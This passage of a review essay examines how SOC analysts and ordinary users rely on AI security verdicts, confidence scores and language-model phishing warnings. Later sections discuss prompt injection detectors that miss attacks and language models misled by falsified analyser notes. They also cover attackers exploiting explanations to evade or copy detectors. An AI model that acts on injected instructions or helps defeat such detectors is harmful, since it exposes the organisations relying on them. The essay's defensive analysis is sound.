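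These ratios are imprecise because each analyst saw only one planted miss, so 46% and 17% represent roughly 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 46 percentage points. That uncertainty alone means the first break-even ratio could be anywhere between about 9 and 32.

### Weaknesses of the trial

The biggest weakness is that the groups in the behaviour table saw their emails in different orders. The control group saw attacks at random points. The aware group saw all the flagged emails first, so its planted miss came later, among 20 otherwise harmless emails. By then analysts may have been tired or have stopped expecting attacks. The blind group had the same order without the verdicts, so its results could have separated the effects of order from the effect of the verdicts, but the table leaves them out.

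The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group, which Bono interprets as analysts using the agent to direct their effort. The order of the emails also complicates this interpretation, because four of the five malicious emails were at the front of the queue, where people may work slowly while the task is new. The paper gives its times in seconds per email, but this seems to be an error, since they fit the totals only if they are in minutes and the last column covers the whole queue.

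Bono made up the rationales for the planted errors. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 email might come with the rationale for a genuine one, and Bono checked that no detail obviously contradicted the email. When a real agent misjudges an attack, its rationale might include a specific false claim that an analyst could catch, or it might be more persuasive than the made-up ones, so the 46% could be too high or too low for real mistakes.

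The trial also cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because the aware group received verdicts, rationales and accuracy figures together. The paper does not report how many analysts opened the rationale file.

The finding about false alarms is less certain than Bono's wording suggests. Each analyst saw one planted false alarm, and the 6-point increase has a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to +25 points. The verdict could have made analysts considerably more likely to endorse false alarms without the trial detecting it.

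Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and independent researchers have not repeated the trial. Microsoft has since released a preview version that extends the agent to some identity and cloud alerts. Analysts may treat the agent's verdicts on these alerts differently, because judging a cloud alert can require knowing how the organisation has set up its systems.

### What analysts did in a working SOC

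A field study found a similar asymmetry between alarms and clearances. For Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC and built an AI assistant based on a language model. The assistant looks up evidence about an alert and drafts the report that closes the ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets that they chose themselves, and the researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. The paper's counts imply these outcomes:

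| Verdict in the AI's draft | Closed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts downgraded 8 of the 30 malicious verdicts and overturned none of the 38 benign ones. They may have relied too much on the benign verdicts, or all 38 may have been right. Nobody independently investigated the tickets, and most SOC tickets are benign anyway.

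The study gives better evidence of how analysts use their own knowledge. They closed 26 uncertain drafts as benign, and 15 of these concerned the same kind of web tunnel, which makes a computer reachable from outside the network. The assistant treated each one as unusual, but the analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels. That knowledge could also mislead them, because an intruder's tunnel might look much like a student's.

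Analysts caught two clear mistakes by comparing the draft with its evidence. In one, the assistant treated malware named in an alert's reference notes as if it had been found on the computer. In the other, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues think such cases should ease worries about over-trust. The cases do show that these analysts checked some drafts, but without independent investigations there is no way to tell from the study how many wrong verdicts they missed.

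At first the analysts hardly used the assistant. It reported its search results as text, and the analysts would not accept them even when they were correct, because they could not tell real results from invented ones without repeating the search. The researchers then made the assistant attach screenshots of the original sources. Only three of the 108 tickets came before this change. In the last four weeks of the study, the analysts used the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

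This fits Fok and Weld's view that people value explanations they can verify. Greater use is evidence of reliance, and by the end of the study one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." But the study did not measure whether screenshots helped analysts reject wrong verdicts. Analysts also kept 98% of the typical draft's text when they had written their own instructions for the assistant, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Either better drafts or less careful reading could explain that difference.

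### Do first impressions last?

An analyst's early experience with a tool might affect how much they rely on it later. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) asked people to triage alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI's help. They report that participants who saw correct recommendations early on often came to accept the AI's advice almost automatically, while those who saw misleading ones early on kept overriding the AI even after it improved. Participants also accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than cautious ones.

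If this is right, two analysts could form opposite habits with the same tool because of what happened on their first day. The evidence is weak, though, because the paper doesn't report the number of participants or any statistical tests, and not all participants were professional analysts.

The design is also hard to reconcile with the conclusions. Malamas and Koutras say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same AI behaviour. If so, nobody met the AI's errors earlier than anyone else, so the timing of errors can't explain differences between participants. The effect of wording is also uncertain. Each alert would have come with the same wording for everyone, so people may have accepted the assertive recommendations because those alerts were easier.

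### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's verdict, whereas Bono's trial tested one. Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives.

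The first display showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and the second gave a rationale of two or three sentences. The third offered counterfactuals, such as how the verdict would change if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The fourth, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let people open a rationale. The paper's results table lacks column labels, but its text makes the order clear:

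| Display | Accuracy | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | "Trust calibration" (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

This seems to contradict the experiments outside security, where adding explanations to a confidence figure helped little. Here, adding an optional rationale to the confidence bar raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Counterfactual explanations also did well, although people found them the most demanding.

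The experiment is much too small to overturn the earlier results. Each display was used for only 96 decisions (24 people times four alerts), so the difference between 65% and 82% is about 17 decisions. The paper does not report whether each alert appeared with all four displays. If not, the alerts shown with the hybrid display may have been easier.

The reported statistics also look too strong. Rajhans reports an F statistic of 18.42 for accuracy. This statistic compares the differences between displays with the random variation in people's scores. Each person gave only four right-or-wrong answers per display, so chance should make the scores vary a lot. I estimate that these averages would normally give an F of about 3, which is on the border of statistical significance. For F to reach 18, people's scores would have to vary far less than they usually do by chance.

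The study had no group without explanations and no group without AI, so the results cannot show whether any display helped. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI was right, or separate people's decisions on its correct verdicts from those on its incorrect ones. If the AI was usually right, the hybrid display could have raised accuracy by making people accept more of its verdicts, whether right or wrong. Rajhans says that novices over-trusted the written rationales, but gives no separate figures for students and analysts.

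The figures for decision changes have the same problem. Rajhans calls the hybrid display's 23% a rate of "justified" reversals, but the definition counts every decision a person changed after reading the explanation, including any changed from right to wrong.

The "trust calibration" column measures how much people said they trusted the tool. Rajhans rescaled questionnaire scores to run from 0 to 100 and did not compare anyone's trust with the AI's accuracy, so a person who completely trusted a useless tool could score 100. The hybrid's score of 77.9 means that people reported more trust in it than in the confidence bar, but the paper does not show that it deserved more trust.

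The questionnaire is hard to identify as well. Rajhans calls it the "Schaffer & Barlow Trust-in-Automation scale", but the paper's reference list includes no work by them, and there appears to be no published scale of that name. The nearest match is a 2016 questionnaire by Schaefer, described on the HRI Scale Database's page *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024). Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be, for example, dependable or unresponsive.

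### Asking experts whether they trust a tool

Two smaller studies asked experts what they thought of a detector whose verdicts came with explanations. In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh built a network detector with 99% accuracy on test data, used LIME to explain its verdicts, and asked nine people to evaluate it. Only one was a cybersecurity engineer. The others were three academics, three machine-learning engineers and two people who frequently answered questions about threat detection on the programming forum Stack Overflow.

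Six of the nine evaluators said they trusted the model because of its explanations, and three said the explanations were not detailed enough. Five thought they might use the model when making decisions. Durojaye and Naiseh set out to examine whether explanations help people detect attacks and spot the tool's errors, but the published results contain only the evaluators' opinions.

A questionnaire can reward too much trust in a model. One of their questions was whether the evaluators could count on the model "to be correct all the time". Someone with calibrated trust should say no, since even this detector got about 1% of its test cases wrong. Yet the paper treats doubts about reliability as a reason to improve the explanations.

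In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) asked 15 Bangladeshi cybersecurity specialists about a network detector with SHAP explanations. The specialists worked through a case study, then rated the system's reliability, its usability and their trust in it on five-point scales.

Ayan and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for trust. Alpha measures whether people who give a high answer to one question tend to give high answers to related ones, not how much they trust the system. For example, if some specialists strongly disagree that the system is dependable and that its warnings are believable, and the rest mildly disagree with both, alpha can be high even though nobody trusts the system. Ayan and colleagues leave measures of actual reliance to future work.

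Neither study had a comparison group that saw the detector without explanations, so neither can show that LIME or SHAP increased even reported trust.

### What practitioners want from explanations

Interviews can reveal what analysts would use an explanation for, even though they cannot show whether it would improve decisions. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022, before SOCs began to use language-model agents widely. They described four kinds of explanation and asked about each:

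| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had encountered it |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | 15 of 18 | 3 |
| Confidence | 14 of 18 | 7 |
| Similar past examples | 16 of 18 | 3 |
| Relevant history of the file or address | 16 of 18 | 4 |

Most of these opinions were therefore predictions about tools the practitioners had not used. Two people thought none of the four would meet their needs.

Ten of the practitioners wanted to judge whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the security event. Confidence scores could help with judging the model, for example if verdicts below 70% were sent to a person, but nobody mentioned using the scores to understand an event. An analyst investigating the port scan would learn more from a list of earlier scans from the same address than from the 87% confidence score.

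Evidence that looked useful still needed the right context. One practitioner wanted similar examples from the previous 90 to 120 days, because attackers' campaigns change. Another said examples from everywhere had confused people, and examples from the organisation's own environment were more practical. Practitioners also asked for advice on what to do next, such as which addresses to block. One doubted this would help, because the advice might contradict their SOC's approved procedures.

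One practitioner in Mink and colleagues' study feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. Bono later tested much the same situation by planting wrong verdicts on real attacks, and nearly half of the analysts who saw the wrong verdict and could read its rationale missed the attack. Another practitioner wanted tools to warn users that the machine could be wrong. Bono's aware group had such a warning in the 95% accuracy figure.

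More recent work suggests that explanations still fit poorly into analysts' routines. Ndichu and colleagues list the most persistent barriers as weak integration with other tools, formats that do not match the concepts analysts work with, and delays during live investigations. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes an earlier deployment in which analysts made little use of an explanation tool and their accuracy did not improve.

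## Do ordinary users trust the right phishing warnings?

Unlike a SOC analyst, who is paid to judge alerts, an ordinary user who gets a phishing warning is usually trying to do something else, such as pay a bill or answer a colleague, and the warning gets in the way. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that multitasking and a heavy memory load severely impair people's ability to detect phishing. Users also see few warnings, so they have little chance to learn how often the warnings are right, and they can lose their own money or accounts if they make a mistake.

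A warning appears only when the detector classifies an email or website as dangerous. A user can therefore over-rely on the detector by heeding a false alarm, or under-rely on it by ignoring a correct warning. If the detector misses a phishing email, the user has no warning to question.

Heeding a false alarm usually does little harm, because someone who avoids a link in a genuine email from a bank can still type in the bank's address. If falling for phishing is 50 times as bad as that detour, the formula used for alerts gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 51, so the user should heed any warning with at least a 2% chance of being right.

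People sometimes ignore uncertain phishing warnings even when they can lose money. In the experiment described in *Security education against Phishing*, people shopped for tickets under time pressure and lost money if they bought from a bad site. Nobody bought from sites that an anti-phishing tool clearly identified as bad, but 40% risked money on bargains from sites that the tool flagged only as potentially risky.

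### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when automated advice about an email contains mistakes. They surveyed 489 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and measured how accurately and confidently people detected phishing with and without guidance. The study compared three kinds of advice:

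- Generic advice consisted of basic tips like those often found online.
- Perfect advice gave accurate tips based on features of the particular email.
- Realistic advice was similar but contained occasional errors of the kind an AI system might make.

Such errors can arise when a program misreads an email. For example, it might warn that a link in a shop's email leads to an unrelated company when it leads to the shop's usual delivery service.

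Advice about the particular email improved accuracy more than generic tips did, but errors in the advice sometimes made people less accurate. *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), a short summary of the study, concludes that wrong advice can do more harm than good. The overall effect depends on how often the advice is wrong, though the conclusion may hold for a single email. Suppose people judge 60% of emails correctly with generic tips, 75% with correct specific advice and 40% with wrong specific advice. If 10% of the specific advice is wrong, their overall accuracy is 71.5%. In this example, specific advice becomes worse than generic tips only when more than about 43% of it is wrong.

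This calculation assumes that a mistake affects only the email it concerns. But a user who catches one mistake may start to doubt correct advice, so a fall in average accuracy can reflect under-reliance as well as over-reliance. The direction of the error also matters, because advice that wrongly reassures a user can lead to a stolen password. Even the professionals in Microsoft's trial missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI agent had wrongly cleared.

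### Warnings that explain themselves

Most email programs show phishing warnings as a banner, which people often overlook. Browsers use active warnings, which interrupt the user but rarely explain what is suspicious about the site. *APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024) presents a tool that uses a language model to write the missing explanation. The tool extracts an email's text and links, and can add security scan results for the links. It then asks GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether the email is phishing and which features suggest that it is. If the email seems to be phishing, the model writes a short explanation for the warning.

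GPT-4o classified 97% of the test emails correctly, or 99% with extra information about links. Desolda and colleagues then asked 20 people about the explanations. Their answers suggested that the explanations could be more understandable, interesting and trustworthy than the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, or a warning with an explanation written by a person. The study measured people's impressions, so it does not show whether they would heed the right warnings.

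Some of the same researchers later measured decisions. In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) told participants that they were testing a new email program for a fictional office worker called Alice. The inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. If a participant clicked a link in either phishing email or in one of the genuine ones, a warning appeared, and they could go back or continue. Each person could therefore see two correct warnings and one false one.

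The 750 participants formed five groups of 150. One group's warnings contained explanations written by experts, and the other four had explanations from one of two older language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Each model wrote feature-based explanations for one group and counterfactual ones for another. The feature-based ones named a suspicious feature, the danger and the possible consequences. The counterfactual ones described what would have made the email safe. This table shows how often people ignored a warning and continued to the site:

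| Explanation | Ignored a right warning | Ignored the wrong warning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, feature-based | About 10% | 9.8% |
| Language models, feature-based | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Language models, counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

People ignored the wrong warning at most 3 percentage points more often than the right ones, and slightly less often when they saw counterfactual explanations. They ignored right warnings about 10% to 12% of the time (under-reliance) and followed the wrong one 86% to 90% of the time (over-reliance). If they could tell right warnings from wrong ones, they would have ignored the wrong one much more often. The comparison is rough because the wrong warning was about a Facebook email, while the right ones were about fake Amazon and Instagram emails.

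People could have checked the false alarm by reading the link's address, which began with www.facebook.com. Llama's feature-based warning showed the full address but described it as an imitation of the original Facebook link. About 86% of the people who saw this warning still turned back. They may not have known how to read the address, or may not have bothered, since Alice was fictional and they lost nothing by turning back.

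The researchers rejected two language models, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they could not get either one to explain why the genuine email was phishing. In a real email program, a model's failure to justify a warning could be another useful sign of a false alarm, depending on how often the model also failed to explain correct warnings.

People who saw counterfactual explanations heeded the false alarm more often, although the paper's summary says that these explanations reduced false-positive rates. The paper counts ignoring a false alarm as the better response, so counterfactual explanations did worse here, if anything. The difference between 14.1% and 10.0% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

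Cau and colleagues also conclude that language models can replace expert writers without reducing protection. They found no statistically significant differences between expert-written explanations and Claude's, but that does not prove the two are equally good. The participants who saw expert-written explanations also came from an earlier study, so random assignment did not ensure that they were comparable with the other groups.

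### Liking a warning and using it well

People rated Llama's warnings as significantly easier to understand than the expert-written ones. But people who saw Llama's feature-based warnings ignored 14.6% of the correct ones, compared with 7.5% for Claude's (or 8.9% elsewhere in the paper). Cau and colleagues call this a "Readability-Security Paradox" and suggest that Llama's neutral tone made the danger seem smaller. The difference in behaviour was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.084), so the paradox may not be real. Still, warnings that are clearly easier to understand do not necessarily lead to clearly better behaviour.

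Higher reported trust can accompany the wrong decision. Among people who saw Llama's feature-based warnings, those who trusted the warning more were less likely to correctly ignore the false alarm. This is one of many results the researchers tested, but anyone relying only on a questionnaire would have counted that trust as a success.

Low ratings can be misleading too. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), a study of scam messages, younger participants rated the AI's help lower than others did but still recognised scams more accurately than young people without it.

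In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025) looked for a different benefit of explained warnings, teaching people to recognise phishing when no warning appears. Their program, PhishXplain, runs a small language model on the user's computer. When the browser flags a website, the model selects up to four suspicious features from a list of 26 and fills in a prepared sentence about each. The program also outlines the features on a screenshot of the site. In a month-long test, it explained 94% of the 7,091 phishing sites that Google's filter detected. The researchers checked 1,368 of the features it listed and found that 96% were correct.

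In a test of PhishXplain, 150 people saw warnings about four phishing sites. Half saw PhishXplain's explanations and half saw generic warnings. Everyone then judged screenshots of eight other sites, four of them phishing, without any warnings. The people who had seen explanations were more accurate at detecting phishing and naming its signs, with the greatest improvement among those who knew least about security. They also reported more trust in the warnings.

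That extra trust was harmless in the experiment because every site that triggered a warning was phishing. PhishXplain could make a false alarm more convincing, because the model looks for suspicious features only after the browser has flagged a site. The 96% figure does not measure this risk, since it also comes from confirmed phishing sites.

In *PiMRef* (2025), ten people judged five phishing emails and five urgent but genuine security notices, which were easy to mistake for phishing. Another ten judged the same emails with explanations that highlighted who the sender claimed to be and what the email asked the reader to do. The second group was significantly more accurate and about 13.5 seconds faster per email. The reported statistics imply a very large difference of about 2.4 standard deviations, though 20 people are too few to estimate it precisely. The researchers counted "unsure" as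 a wrong answer, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from people being more willing to give a definite answer.

### Stated and experienced reliability

A tool could tell users how often its warnings are right, or let them learn this from experience, instead of explaining each warning. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) compared these approaches in two experiments on phishing emails. The experiments varied the detection system's reliability, whether people received a description of it, whether they got feedback, and how difficult the emails were.

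Feedback improved trust calibration on both objective and subjective measures. Describing the system's reliability increased only subjective trust, meaning the trust people reported. Calibration here concerns the reliability of the whole system, so people can be well calibrated without knowing which verdicts to doubt. Unlike the reliability description, the stated confidence figure in the experiment on guessing incomes did change what people did, possibly because it varied from case to case and people could use it to decide which predictions to doubt.

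How much a user should trust a tool also depends on its verdict and on how much harm a mistake would do. If falling for phishing would do serious harm, a user has good reason both to doubt the tool when it calls a website safe and to heed even a weak warning. A single measure of trust therefore cannot distinguish a user who sensibly doubts the tool's reassurances from one who ignores its warnings.

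Walton College's *Phishing for Billions When Accuracy Isn't Enough* describes research in which users relied too little on anti-phishing tools, even though the tools were 100% accurate. It also says that people are overconfident in their ability to spot scams, which would give them a reason to overrule even a perfect tool.

Outside the laboratory, users rarely get the feedback that helped in the 2018 experiments. People who heed a false alarm usually never learn that it was false, and if they ignore a correct warning and enter a password on a fake site, they may notice nothing for weeks, so the warning seems false. Experience can therefore teach people to distrust correct warnings. In several groups in Cau and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were familiar with the warning were more likely to ignore it, though this does not show that familiarity was the cause.

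False alarms can also seem harmless in a short experiment, because a single session cannot measure how people respond to them over time. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that even false alerts made people less likely to choose to click links, but it warns that constant false alerts could eventually lead people to ignore similar ones.

Even immediate feedback does not always help. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns involving 19,341 university employees. Anyone who clicked a link immediately saw a page explaining the mistake. After adjusting for differences between employees, they estimated that clicking and then seeing this page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click in the next campaign. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this effect, but pages that marked the suspicious signs in the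 email slightly increased it.

PhishXplain also marks suspicious signs, and it helped people judge websites a few minutes later. The university's campaigns were almost three months apart on average, so the benefit of such explanations may fade. Employees also got the lessons only after making mistakes, and the lessons covered the emails rather than how far to trust a detector.

There is less evidence on whether explanations help ordinary users recognise a false alarm. Cau and colleagues tested only warnings with explanations, citing an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues in which explanations reduced the share of phishing warnings people ignored from 20.8% to 11.8%. Their results therefore cannot show whether explanations also made people more likely to heed the false alarm. The PhishXplain experiment had unexplained warnings but no false alarms. In the *PiMRef* study, the comparison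 group saw only the emails, so the benefit could have come from any kind of help.

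## What changes when an attacker can influence the score or the explanation?

Calibration describes a group of verdicts, and an attacker can change which files are in the group. Suppose a malware detector clears 10,000 files at 99% confidence and 100 of them are malicious, so the stated confidence is accurate. An attacker then discovers that one of the 100 gets through and sends 1,000 variants that the detector scores the same way. Now 1,100 of the 11,000 cleared files are malicious, so verdicts at 99% confidence are right only 90% of the time, and they are wrong for every file the attacker sent.

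Recalibrating on the new files would lower the displayed figure to 90%. But harmless files with the same score would get 90% too, and the attacker could move on to another kind of file.

Drift undermines conformal prediction's guarantees, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that deliberately altered inputs do too. Researchers have developed robust versions, but *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that their guarantees hold only for a stated threat model, such as an attacker who can change no more than a set number of features.

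Planted false evidence can make confidence scores much less reliable. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), AI models that choose actions had calibration errors below 4% on ordinary inputs. In one test with planted false evidence, average confidence was 76% but accuracy was 36.6%.

As in the earlier base-rate example, a low overall calibration error can hide poor scores for attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a text to hijack a language model that reads it. One of Meta's detectors had an overall calibration error of 0.06 on 778 harmless documents and 60 that contained injected scams or misinformation. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 0.91, meaning the detector gave the average attack about a 9% chance of being an attack. Attacks made up 7% of the documents, so a tool that called every document harmless with complete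 certainty would have had an overall error of 0.07.

Biswas also reports that the detectors gave the attacks they missed, on average, at least a 99% probability of being harmless. The cut-offs made this almost inevitable. Meta's detector flagged anything it gave more than about a 0.4% chance of being an attack, so any attack it missed must have been scored as at least about 99.6% likely to be harmless. It caught 47 of the 60 attacks at this cut-off. Its score was badly misleading as a probability but still useful for ranking.

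### Explanations that defend wrong answers

Attackers can also exploit explanations. Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity* that attackers can use explanations to evade detection. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* that attackers can make explanations misleading.

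Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. They gave 205 people 40 general-knowledge questions each, along with an AI's answers and explanations. Ten of the answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and the explanations defended them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating:

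| Main reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Share of ratings (wrong answers / right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | 65% / 65% |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | 20% / 25% |

People could tell right answers from wrong ones when they judged by their own knowledge, but when they judged by the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (p = 0.25). The explanations seem to have been about equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio close to 1.

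People's trust in the wrong answers, at 4.53, was only a little above the midpoint of the scale. Their lukewarm trust in the right answers was as much of a problem. Across all ratings, whatever the reason, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones.

Participants chose their own reasons, and someone who already knows the answer will naturally cite knowledge, so the table doesn't show that telling people to use their own knowledge would protect them. The results by difficulty fit this interpretation. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

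The experiment also can't show how much trust the explanations added, because nobody saw the wrong answers without them. None of the tasks involved security, and the participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Participants reported their own trust, so it is unclear how many would have acted on a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan think the effect could be larger in more complex settings, but acknowledge that experts may respond differently.

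### When another AI reads the evidence

Security teams also give evidence to language models. A model that looks for vulnerabilities in code may receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. If a bug or an attacker makes the notes wrong, the model has the same problem as a human analyst given a misleading explanation.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how far models defer to such notes. They used 916 pairs of functions written in C or C++, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Their analyser listed risky operations, such as reading from an array, and the checks that made them safe. Every model audited functions with true notes, and also with notes about the same operations that the researchers had falsified in one of two ways:

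- A false assurance said that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked.
- A false alarm said that a repaired function lacked a check it contained.

A model could refute either kind by reading the function. The study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later also did significantly worse with false assurances, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 models. The DeepSeek model even cleared more of the repaired functions after a false alarm (79%, versus 67% with true notes), apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

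The models varied, however. Two of the first four found 87% to 90% of the vulnerable functions regardless of the notes, but they also labeled most of the repaired functions vulnerable. False notes can do little to change the verdicts of a model that already labels most functions vulnerable.

The difference seems to arise mainly because models check alarms more often than assurances. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false claims in alarms and 76% of those in assurances. Assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, since the model has to establish that a check is missing from the code. In 48 of 57 cases, it refuted every false alarm about the function, but it refuted every false assurance in only 36.

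Human analysts showed a similar pattern in Microsoft's phishing trial, where wrong clearances swayed them more than wrong alarms did. This helps attackers, who usually want their activity to look harmless.

Liu and Gao then tried to make the models more careful. Printing the relevant line of code beside each claim did not help, even when the line contradicted the claim. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first test, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. Prompts that seem to fix the problem on one set of examples may therefore fail on another.

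Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and the audit then showed which claims the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, Qwen-Plus, improved by 6 points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

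The design favoured this method by including false assurances only about vulnerable functions, so a refuted assurance always pointed towards a real flaw. In practice, an analyser could also give a wrong reason why a safe function is safe, and refuting that reason might cause a false alarm.

### Testing with realistic changes

Stability tests can reveal verdicts and explanations that are easy to manipulate if they use changes an attacker could make. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used two standard methods to alter network records so that a neural network would misclassify them, then corrected the altered records to obey protocol rules. At one attack strength, the corrections reduced the success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% for one method and from 74.6% to 58.8% for the other. Testing with records that broke protocol rules therefore exaggerated the danger, but more than half the attacks still worked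 after correction.

An attacker who followed the protocol rules from the start might succeed more often, because no later correction would undo part of the attack. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that test to future work, so their lower figures may understate the risk.

Random changes are a weak test because an attacker can keep searching for one that works. If 1 in 1,000 small changes reverses a verdict, 100 random trials have about a 90% chance of missing all of them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that tools for detecting manipulated inputs often do well against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker knows how the tools work. Testers therefore need to design attacks against the specific defence they are evaluating.

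Even a thorough stability test would not show that a verdict is right. Tolay points out that an explanation can be stable even when the detector relies on inappropriate features.

### Tying explanations to records

Requiring explanations to cite records makes invented evidence easier to catch. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes this approach for money-laundering alerts. A language model must cite at least one labelled record in every paragraph and list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. A program then checks that the cited records exist and that details such as total amounts match them. If a check fails, the model must correct its report.

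This would catch an invented record, but it might not catch a real one that doesn't support the claim, or reveal that the model left out the most important record. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence justifies the verdict. The code-auditing results suggest that putting a source beside a claim is not enough to make a language model compare them.

The record itself may also be false. An intruder who controls a computer might rename it "inventory-scanner", and an explanation that accurately quoted the name would pass the check. The organisation's maintenance schedule would be better evidence if the intruder could not edit it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan similarly propose marking each number and citation in an explanation as verified or unverifiable, but did not test whether this helps people reject wrong answers.

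### Adding a second detector

A second detector helps most when it catches the attacks that the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites research on backup systems, which found that reliability depends on how often the parts fail together. In security, an attacker can look for inputs that defeat both detectors.

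Buying systems from different vendors does not guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which combining AI models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. The paper adds that vendors often train on overlapping public data, build on shared models and use the same tests.

Biswas found that two detectors from different vendors each missed 69% of attacks whose hidden instructions were not obviously harmful, such as an order to translate the text. About 48% of these attacks would get past both detectors if their failures were independent, and 69% would if their failures overlapped completely. A general-purpose language model that Biswas also used as a detector missed about 80%.

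Adding detectors can also add false alarms. On the same documents, one of the two detectors flagged 40% of the harmless ones and the other flagged 14.5%. A rule that flagged a document whenever either detector did would flag at least 40% of the harmless ones, and possibly more than half.

Perin and colleagues suggest that an organisation receiving an alert from another network could check it against its own model before acting. This could stop some false alarms from spreading, but it would not find attacks that never triggered an alert.

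### Limiting who sees explanations

An explanation can help an attacker by revealing how the detector works. In the earlier port-scan example, the counterfactual explanation showed that 12 connections instead of 400 would have looked harmless, which is as useful to an attacker as to an analyst.

*Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. Some attacks copy the model, some determine whether a particular record was in its training data, and others reconstruct private information. In one experiment, researchers copied a model that recognises handwritten digits, and reached 95% accuracy with only 10 queries when the answers included a detailed type of explanation, compared with 1,000 when the answers were plain labels. A SOC's detector would probably be harder to copy, but the comparison shows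 how much an explanation can disclose.

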